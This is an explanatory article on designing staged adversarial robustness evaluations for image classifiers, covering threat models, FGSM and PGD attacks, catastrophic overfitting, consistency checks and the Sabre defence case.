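# Designing a staged adversarial robustness evaluation: from fast checks to attack ensembles

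## Robust accuracy and what an attack can prove

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice, yet a network might label the original photograph "cat" and the altered copy "truck". Researchers have known of this effect in neural networks for more than a decade and have only partly reduced it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that an ordinary, undefended image classifier labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may make small changes to each image.

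A robustness evaluation measures how well a model withstands adversarial changes to its input. The evaluator runs an attack on each test image and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. Attacks vary widely in strength and in how much computation they need, so evaluators commonly run them in stages, with fast ones early, and decide after each stage whether to continue. That decision depends on what the results prove. An attack can prove that a model is vulnerable on a given image, but not that it is robust.

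### The threat model

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything. An attacker who can repaint the whole image can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, and then "truck" is the correct label. An evaluation therefore starts from a threat model, which states the limits on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify.

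In most evaluations of image classifiers, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label. A targeted attack pushes the model toward one chosen wrong label. This goal is narrower, but in practice a targeted attack is sometimes better at causing a misclassification, and Carlini and colleagues advise trying both targeted and untargeted attacks.

Capabilities come down to how far the attacker may move the pixels. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a computer holds it as a list of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to the image. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

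$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the threat model allows.

The standard budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted them from earlier work for its public leaderboard of robust models. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most eight steps.

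Each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. At 8/255 in l-infinity, the attacker may shift all 3,072 values at once, for an l2 length of about 1.74, far over the l2 limit of 0.5. Under that l2 limit, the attacker may move a single value through half its range, far more than 8/255. The l2 setting seems to be milder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% across the leaderboard's 20 l2 models and 53.44% across its 98 l-infinity models, though the comparison is loose because the models are different. From here on, the setting is CIFAR-10 with l-infinity and ε = 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

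A budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. At an l-infinity budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can then beat guessing. Small budgets avoid that problem but are less realistic, since real attackers rotate, crop, print and paste. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, which seems about right. A model that fails against these changes will very probably fail against less restricted attackers too, but passing doesn't show that it would withstand them.

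A white-box attack uses the model's gradients, and a black-box attack uses only its outputs. A white-box threat model permits both, because it gives the attacker the architecture, the weights and the details of any defence. This follows the practice in cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows the algorithm because such secrets leak. Robustness in the white-box setting also implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

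### Gradients and adversarial training

A classifier gives an image one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A loss function combines those scores into a single number that grows as the model's confidence in the true label falls. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, each measuring how fast the loss changes as that value rises. Computing the whole gradient takes one forward pass through the network, which gives the loss, and one backward pass. An attacker with the gradient knows which way to change all the values at once to raise the loss, at least for very small changes.

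Adversarial training puts the same tool to work for the defence. At each training step the developer attacks the current batch of images and then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

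The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the developer solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Even so, adversarial training has lasted better than rival defenses. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it as empirically robust, but notes that it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over from one threat model to another. The most robust l-infinity model in Bunzel's survey, whose entries run to 2024, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

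### The worst case over every allowed change

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation the threat model allows. For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ and a classifier f,

$$\mathrm{RA}_{\text{true}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\big[ f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and xᵢ + δ must remain a valid image. The minimum makes this a worst case: a single bad perturbation anywhere in the allowed region turns the image's 1 into a 0. Making no change is also allowed, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

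Nobody can compute robust accuracy by trying every allowed change to an image. If the attacker may use only whole brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph has 17 options (up to eight steps up or down, or no change), which makes about 10^3,780 candidates. Cleverer exact methods do not scale to large networks either. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

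An attack replaces the exhaustive search with a guided one. Write a(x) for the image that attack a returns, with the convention that it returns x unchanged if it finds nothing. The measured score is

$$\mathrm{RA}_{a} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[ f(a(x_i)) = y_i \big]$$

The true definition takes its minimum over a set of candidates that includes a(xᵢ), so each term in RA_a is at least as large as the corresponding term in RA_true. Hence RA_true ≤ RA_a for any attack, which makes the measured score an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

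The inequality arises because a successful attack proves more about an image than a failed one does. A successful attack produces an altered image, and anyone can check with one forward pass that the model misclassifies it and by subtraction that no value moved more than 8/255. These checks prove that the model is not robust on that image, however crude the attack was. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. The image is then a survivor, a correctly classified input that no attack so far has broken, and a later attack may still break it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry for whole defences, noting that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can be bypassed, whereas the defender has to show that no attack works.

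Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model scored 56.1% against an attack with one gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, measured 44.04% with four stronger attacks on a copy of the model with a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The earlier figures were all correct as upper bounds, but taking 56.1% as the model's robust accuracy would have overstated it by at least twelve points. Another attack could lower the 44.04% figure further. Only certificates, which prove that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on a given input, could provide a lower bound on the true value.

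An ordinary test error estimate may be too high or too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. An attack-based estimate always errs in the model's favour, as Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, and only a better attack, not more test images, can reduce that bias. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack, and it can be very large. The accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that tries to clean images before classifying them, fell from 75% against the kind of attack its designers had used to less than 10% against a stronger one.

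Robust accuracy is measured over the whole test set, but many papers report an attack success rate, which counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues has 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, which correspond to an attack success rate of 47.5%. Because robust accuracy is an average over images, one new adversarial example does not refute a reported score. On a test set of 10,000 images, it lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points.

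Average robust accuracy doesn't show how weak a model is on its weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted mislabelled images in the training data and then searched for small perturbations that restored the right label. On an adversarially trained model, they succeeded for 91.10% of the planted images that the model had learned, compared with an ordinary attack success rate of 36.82% at the same budget. Their setup surely explains some of that gap, since they picked images close to a decision boundary and the perturbation only had to push the model back toward the correct label. Still, the result is fair evidence that a model with respectable average robustness can have almost no margin in some regions.

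### Combining several attacks

If every attack gives an upper bound, an evaluator with two attacks can take the lower of the two scores. There is a better option, which is to combine them image by image. Under the per-example worst case, an image counts as correct only if it survives all the attacks in the set A:

$$\mathrm{RA}_{A} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}\big[ f(a(x_i)) = y_i \big]$$

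Take five images, one of which the model gets wrong even without an attack.

| Image | No attack | After attack A | After attack B | Worst case of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 2 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

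Each attack alone leaves accuracy at 60%. But attack A broke image 2 and attack B broke image 3, and each success proves that the model is not robust on that image, so its true robust accuracy on these five images is at most 40%. Reporting only the two 60% scores would discard that evidence. The combined score is never higher than the lowest score from a single attack, and it is lower whenever each attack breaks an image that the others miss.

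The gap between the strongest single attack and the per-example worst case varies a great deal from model to model. Croce and Hein ran four attacks separately on a defence published by Wang and Zhang in 2019 and measured robust accuracies of 69.62%, 66.77%, 29.73% and 29.10%. The defence's own paper had reported 66.9%. The per-example worst case was 26.93%, so 217 of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly under the strongest single attack but misclassified under another. On a different model in the same study, the strongest attack alone gave 59.54% and all four together gave 59.53%, a difference of one image. Carlini and colleagues, who recommend per-example reporting, concede that the strongest attack alone often comes close to the combined figure. However, nobody knows beforehand which attack will be the strongest.

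Adding attacks tightens the bound on robust accuracy but never makes it exact. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) take the best attack result for each image from a large pool of attacks, but this is the worst case only for that pool. A high score may still come from either a strong defence or weak attacks.

### Gradient masking

The most common reason an attack misses adversarial examples is gradient masking, which makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can come from an operation with no usable derivative, randomness inside the model, or a computation so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Designers sometimes mask gradients without noticing, though some do it on purpose.

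The k-Winners-Take-All defence, for example, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input therefore switches different units on and off, so the gradient at one point is a poor guide to how the model behaves nearby. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. When Croce and Hein tested the defence at ε = 0.031, practically the same budget as 8/255, one gradient-based attack failed to lower accuracy from its clean value of 79.28%. Two others reduced it to 39.99% and 32.34%. A black-box attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together to 18.50%.

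Many defences published before 2020 failed in this or a similar way. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a single machine-learning conference in 2018, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one partly. Adversarial training, also among the nine, withstood their attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they examined. By then nearly every defence paper included adaptive attacks, designed for the particular defence under test. These attacks were not good enough, and Tramèr and colleagues improved on them without new techniques.

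### The usual sequence

Evaluators now tend to start with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. They then run projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, and repeat it from several random starting points. Each new run is called a restart. Next they run AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four different attacks with fixed settings. They run adaptive attacks last, if the defence or the earlier results look suspicious.

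The order in which the attacks run doesn't change the final robust accuracy, except through random variation in their starting points. An image counts as broken if any attack succeeds on it, so the same images withstand the full set in any order.

Evaluators run the attacks that need little compute early so they can catch mistakes, such as a wrongly scaled input or a masked gradient, before those mistakes spoil hours of later work. This order also saves compute, since once one of these attacks succeeds on an image, there is no need to run a slower one on it. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes an automated testing framework, also puts fast screening checks before the compute-heavy attacks, for reliability and efficiency.

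## First checks: clean accuracy, random noise and a one-step attack

An evaluation begins with checks that take minutes. The unit of compute for these checks is a pass, which is one forward or one backward run of one image through the network.

### Clean accuracy

Measuring clean accuracy takes one forward pass per image, or 10,000 passes for the CIFAR-10 test set. The result is an upper bound on every later score, and it shows whether the evaluator has loaded the model correctly.

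A common mistake is to leave the network in training mode. In this mode, dropout layers switch off random units, and batch normalization layers rescale values inside the network using statistics from the current batch. The evaluator then attacks a model whose answer for one image depends on chance and on the other images in the batch. Evaluation mode turns dropout off and makes batch normalization use stored statistics instead.

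The stored statistics can also be wrong. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, evaluated networks whose weights were a running average over training, and found that with outdated statistics they did no better than chance. Recomputing the statistics on 4,096 training images solved the problem. An attack on the faulty version would have produced a very low robust accuracy, which an evaluator could easily blame on the defence. So if clean accuracy differs noticeably from the developer's figure, it is worth finding out why before running any attacks.

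A single clean accuracy figure isn't enough for defences that refuse to classify inputs that look suspicious. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy changes as the defence rejects more inputs.

### Random noise

The next check adds random noise to each image, with no value changing by more than ε, and counts how many images the model still gets right. It needs only forward passes, and with one draw of noise per image it takes as much compute as measuring clean accuracy. For a more thorough search, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 draws per image. On 100 images that is a million passes, far more than a one-step attack needs on the whole test set.

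Random noise is a weak attack because most of its changes cancel out. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the expected effect of noise on a linear score is zero. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 colour values, with all weights the same size, m. If each value moves by 8/255 in a random direction, the score typically shifts by about 1.7m, up or down. If every value moves in the direction that lowers the score, it falls by 96m, about 55 times as far.

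Noise at the standard budget should barely lower the accuracy of an adversarially trained model. If accuracy drops sharply, the most likely explanation is a scaling error, such as adding 8 instead of 8/255 to values that run from 0 to 1. If accuracy holds, the evaluator has learned very little about how the model withstands attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images of handwritten digits, then attacked the networks with one gradient step. The networks misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked images, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise.

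The noise results become useful again later. If noise breaks an image that a gradient attack failed to break, the gradient attack needs work.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to choose a direction for every value at once. Write g for the gradient of the loss at the image x. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is roughly

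$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j$$

The l-infinity budget limits each δⱼ separately, so each term is largest when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as gⱼ. That gives the attack:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

Clipping keeps the result a valid image. The attack uses only the sign of each slope, so a value with a tiny slope moves as far as one with a steep slope.

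This example uses an "image" with four values and a linear classifier whose score is a weighted sum of those values plus 1. The classifier outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. The true label is "cat", the loss is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and ε is 0.1.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | |
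| Original image | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 (cat) |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.76 | 1.13 | −0.38 | 0.76 | |
| Change | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | |
| Altered image | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.3 (truck) |

No value moved by more than 0.1, but the score fell by 0.8. Of the 16 ways to move the four values each up or down by 0.1, only two change the label. With thousands of values instead of four, random noise has almost no chance of producing one that does.

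For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change to the input within the allowed region. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network, FGSM only estimates the worst-case change from the gradient at one point. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) state in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this estimate is sure to be optimal when the gradient is constant throughout the allowed region.

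The attack takes three passes per image: a forward pass to compute the loss, a backward pass to compute the gradient, and a second forward pass to test the model on the altered image. The full test set therefore takes 30,000 passes. The first forward pass also gives the model's prediction on the unaltered image, so the evaluator can measure clean accuracy in the same run.

If accuracy collapses under FGSM, that is very informative, because every successful attack is a proven adversarial example. Undefended networks usually fail this way. High accuracy shows only that the model was usually right on the one altered version of each image that FGSM produced. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM as the only attack, noting that its inventors designed it to demonstrate how linear neural networks are, not to measure robustness.

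### Catastrophic overfitting

The best evidence against trusting a high FGSM score comes from models trained on FGSM. Adversarial training with PGD, the iterative attack, is slow because every training step runs a many-step attack. Training with FGSM needs only one extra gradient per step, but accuracy under PGD can drop to zero within an epoch or two (an epoch is one run through the training data). Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Their plain FGSM-trained model had a clean accuracy of 85.18% and a PGD accuracy of 0.00%. When they started each FGSM step from a random point instead, PGD accuracy was 44.01%.

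Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked accuracy under FGSM and PGD during a training run. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. An evaluator who saw only the FGSM figures would have concluded that the model had become twice as robust.

They also measured how closely the gradient at an image matches the gradient at a random nearby point, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image, so after the drop it misses adversarial examples that PGD still finds by recomputing the gradient after every small step. This is unintentional gradient masking.

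Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Wong and colleagues suspected a lack of variety, because plain FGSM moves almost every value by exactly ε and a model might learn to withstand only those changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD perturbations with every value pushed out to exactly ε. The model reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, which is strong evidence that variety isn't what matters. They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the straight-line guess more accurate. In their experiments, the random start stopped helping at ε = 10/255, where robust accuracy was 0%.

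*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to a weak attack rather than to the training data.

Pan has since examined the collapse in finer detail by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights from a healthy average to their collapsed values barely changed the training loss, so minimizing that loss did little to move them back.

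A short iterative attack can also miss the collapse. After the collapse, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%. Each step was 2/255, so the attack could move a value at most 6/255 from where it started. Wong and colleagues recommended a five-step PGD attack on a single batch as a quick test for catastrophic overfitting. That worked in their experiments, but Pan's result is a good reason to use ten steps or more.

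### Single-step training in 2026

Single-step training has improved greatly since 2020. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared 21 training methods, most of them single-step, using the same network and schedule and three runs for each method. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 results. NuAT, LIET, SSAT and ELLE are single-step methods with different safeguards against collapse.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | After 50-step PGD | After AutoAttack (± standard deviation) | Training time |
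|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 48.27% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 1,902 s |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 51.46% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 s |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 1,996 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 47.19% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s |

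The best single-step training methods come within a point of PGD training's robust accuracy in well under half the time, so training on one-step attacks is not in itself a reason to dismiss a model.

Collapse is still common, however. Pan counted 11 collapsed runs in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 records. Most of the lost robustness doesn't appear in the table because, for each run, Pan and Yao kept the version of the network that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images. That is probably why the table lists plain FGSM training at 37.28% instead of zero. When Pan repeated FGSM training under the same protocol, it collapsed around epoch 20 of 100 in all three runs. ELLE's very large spread would be consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%.

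A single-step method that does well on CIFAR-10 can do poorly on other datasets. NuAT, the best single-step method in the table, scored only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, while LIET scored 26.64%. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) trained models on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. N-FGSM, an established single-step method, reached 74.86% clean accuracy but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. Their method, which adapts how far the one-step attack moves each image during training, reached 84.88% clean accuracy and 35.54% under AutoAttack. An evaluator therefore has to test each trained model, since its training method's results on another dataset, or even in another run, may not carry over.

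### Consistency tests

Some attacks must do at least as well as others if everything is working. Carlini and colleagues turned several of these relationships into tests that mostly check the attack rather than the model.

**Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks.** PGD with a single full-sized step is essentially FGSM, so a well-tuned PGD attack should never do worse than FGSM. If it does, the iterative attack is usually at fault, for example because it has a bug or its step size is too large. Plotting the loss for one image after each step can help diagnose the problem. The loss should mostly rise, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

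A model that passes this test may still have masked gradients, and the gap between the two attacks is a clue. In the run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM before the collapse. If PGD is a far stronger attack than FGSM on a model, the FGSM score is not a useful measure of that model's robustness.

**Attack success should rise with ε.** A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If an attack succeeds less often as the budget grows, it is missing adversarial examples that it could find with a smaller budget.

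With FGSM, the fault may lie in the model's loss surface rather than in the code. FGSM always takes a single step of size ε, so it can overshoot an adversarial example closer to the input. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, found that the loss under FGSM rose steadily with ε in a PGD-trained model but not in an FGSM-trained one. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed model that had trained at ε = 8/255 and found that its FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255.

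Testing several budgets with FGSM takes little extra compute, because the gradient at the original image does not depend on ε and each extra budget needs only one more forward pass. An image that the model misclassifies at 2/255 also counts as broken at 8/255, because the smaller change is within the larger budget.

**Accuracy should fall to chance when ε is very large.** At ε = 0.5, where the attacker can make every image the same grey, accuracy on CIFAR-10 should be no higher than 10%. With no limit, accuracy should reach zero. A higher score means that a bug or masked gradients are making the attack miss adversarial examples that certainly exist, so its failures at 8/255 are not evidence of robustness.

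### The Sabre case

Sabre is a defence that filters an input before passing it to an adversarially trained network. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted it in 2024. Its designers, Diallo and Patras, reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) changed one line of their evaluation code, and accuracy fell to 0%.

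The line involved BPDA, a technique that replaces the gradient of part of a model with a stand-in, which is useful when that part has no usable gradient. Sabre's filter did have one, but the evaluation code ignored it and treated the filter as if it returned its input unchanged. The attack therefore followed a much worse gradient than the one available until Carlini removed the stand-in.

The consistency tests would have exposed the problem, and the published results already violated several of them. Sabre's reported accuracy at ε = 0.5 was about 93%, which is impossible against a working attack. On a set of speech recordings, accuracy was 83.57% without an attack, 91.21% under FGSM and 95.68% under twenty-step PGD. Both attacks raised accuracy, and the iterative attack raised it more than the one-step attack. The designers had not tried random noise or any attack that works without gradients.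 Carlini gave the language model GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and a screenshot from the paper, and it identified two of the contradictions.

Diallo and Patras then released three more versions of the code. Each had a new problem with its gradients, and Carlini broke each with a tiny change.

| Code version | Problem | Change to the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A stand-in replaced a usable gradient | Remove the stand-in | 0% |
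| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Add a stand-in for that step | 0% |
| Third | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while searching | 0% |
| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy to 100% | Step in the opposite direction | 4% |

Sabre's designers replied to an early copy of the critique. They said accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre filters noisier inputs more strongly, and that even unaltered inputs contain noise. This could explain why those particular attacks failed, but not why a competent attacker would fail, since an attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

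In response to the result at ε = 0.5, they accepted that damaging changes exist but said that no attack is guaranteed to find them. That is true, but if an attack can't find changes that certainly exist, its failures at smaller budgets aren't evidence of robustness either.

They also argued that iterative attacks would beat one-step attacks only if the software stopped altering an image once the model misclassified it, which standard versions don't do. This argument has some merit, because an attack that continues past that point can produce an image the model classifies correctly again. Saving every adversarial example found along the way solves this problem.

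Finally, they said their threat model covered only attackers who use gradients, so it excluded noise and gradient-free attacks. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, which seems clearly right.

### The limits of the checklist

Carlini and colleagues warn evaluators not to follow their checklist mechanically, calling its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They write that a worthless defence could pass every test, while some of the strongest defences then known, including PGD-based adversarial training, didn't meet every recommendation. They included each item because it would have revealed a flaw in some earlier evaluation, and they expected the common mistakes to change over time.

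SSAT's results in the FastAT benchmark show that an evaluation can look sound and still greatly overestimate robustness. Pan and Yao measured a clean accuracy of 84.80%, which fell to 52.40% under ten steps of PGD, 51.70% under twenty and 51.46% under fifty. Accuracy fell as the attack got longer and then leveled off, as it should, but AutoAttack lowered it to 38.33%.

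## The iterative attack: projected gradient descent with restarts

Unlike FGSM, projected gradient descent (PGD) can change course where the loss surface bends, because it computes a new gradient after each small step. From a starting point x⁽⁰⁾ close to the original image x, it repeats the update

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

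where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed region. Under an l-infinity budget, the projection handles each colour value z_j separately:

$$\Pi(z)_j = \min\big\{\max\{z_j,\; x_j-\varepsilon,\; 0\},\; x_j+\varepsilon,\; 1\big\}$$

Under an l∞ budget, the projection returns any value that has moved too far to the nearest allowed value and leaves the others unchanged. Under an l2 budget, it shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. The name "projected gradient descent" comes from methods that minimize a function, although the attack increases the loss.

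### One run, step by step

The attacker usually starts a run by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value, then clips the result so that it is still a valid image.

The table shows how two of an image's 3,072 values change during a made-up run with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Values are in units of 1/255. Value A can range from 92 to 108, but value B can range only from 242 to 255 because no colour value can exceed 255.

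| | Slope at A | Value A | Slope at B | Value B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | | 100 | | 250 | cat |
| Random start | | 103 | | 249 | cat |
| Step 1 | + | 105 | + | 251 | cat |
| Step 2 | + | 107 | + | 253 | cat |
| Step 3 | + | 109, projected to 108 | + | 255 | cat |
| Step 4 | − | 106 | + | 257, projected to 255 | cat |
| Step 5 | + | 108 | − | 253 | truck |

At step 4 the slope at value A has changed sign, so the attack moves that value back down.

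After step 5 the model classifies the image as "truck", and the run should stop there. But Doldo, Everett and colleagues report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) that the PGD implementations in three popular attack libraries complete every step regardless. This wastes a lot of compute, because most successful attacks need only a few steps. The median was two or three on the 12 adversarially robust models they tested.

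Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. The forward pass that checks the new image also supplies the loss for the next gradient, so a run of K steps takes 2K + 1 passes. Survivors use up every step of every restart:

$$\text{passes per survivor} \approx 2 \times \text{steps} \times \text{restarts}$$

With 20 steps and ten restarts, the attack takes about 400 passes per image. If half of the CIFAR-10 test images survive to this stage, it takes about two million passes, compared with 30,000 for FGSM.

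The formula assumes that each restart attacks only the images that have survived so far. The example code in SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for an attack library, runs PGD three times on the same 20 images, although the first run already lowers accuracy to 0%. Repeating the attack on every image is harmless in a demonstration, but on a full test set it could take several times as much compute.

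### Choosing the step size

The combined length of the steps has to be enough to cross the allowed region. A random start can put an input value at one edge when the adversarial example lies at the other, 2ε away. Crossing that distance takes eight steps at a step size of ε/4 and 20 steps at ε/10, so a 20-step run at ε/10 would need every step for the crossing.

If the steps are too long, the attack keeps jumping over the places where the loss is highest. With a step size of 2ε, every step moves each input value with a nonzero gradient to one end of its range, so the attack visits little except the corners of the allowed region.

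Croce and Hein compared three step sizes on dozens of models, using 100 steps and five restarts. On the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.93% with a step size of ε/10, 44.83% with ε/4 and 46.46% with 2ε. The two smaller sizes are practically equal, and ε/4 is a sensible default. But on one of Wang and Zhang's defences, the same step sizes gave 69.63%, 69.10% and 61.03%, so the largest step gave the strongest attack by eight points. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss surface so much that something close to an informed random search works better than following the gradient. An evaluator who finds that very large steps work best should therefore suspect gradient masking.

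In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues recommend reducing the step size during the attack. They start at 0.1, about three times the perturbation budget, and divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They also replace the sign of the gradient with Adam, a standard optimizer that scales each value's step using its recent gradients. They found the common choice of signed steps of about ε/10 suboptimal on every model they had tested over a year, though they warn that their own settings also need tuning for each model. AutoAttack adjusts the step size automatically, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it.

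### Testing for convergence

An attack has converged when more steps no longer break more images. The simplest test is to plot the share of images broken so far against the number of steps. A broken image stays broken, so this curve never falls. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the curve levels off, then doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack breaks more images.

They report that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but cite one case where the attack needed a million. The number of steps needed is proportional to the perturbation budget and inversely proportional to the step size, so an evaluator who halves the step size should double the number of steps.

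If the accuracy curve is still falling at the last step, the score is a valid but loose upper bound. The attack needs more steps or a better step size for the curve to flatten. Limited compute is a poor reason to stop early, because hardly any realistic threat model has an attacker who can run 100 steps but not 1,000. If the evaluator has to stop anyway, the report should include the curve to show readers that a longer attack would probably have lowered the score.

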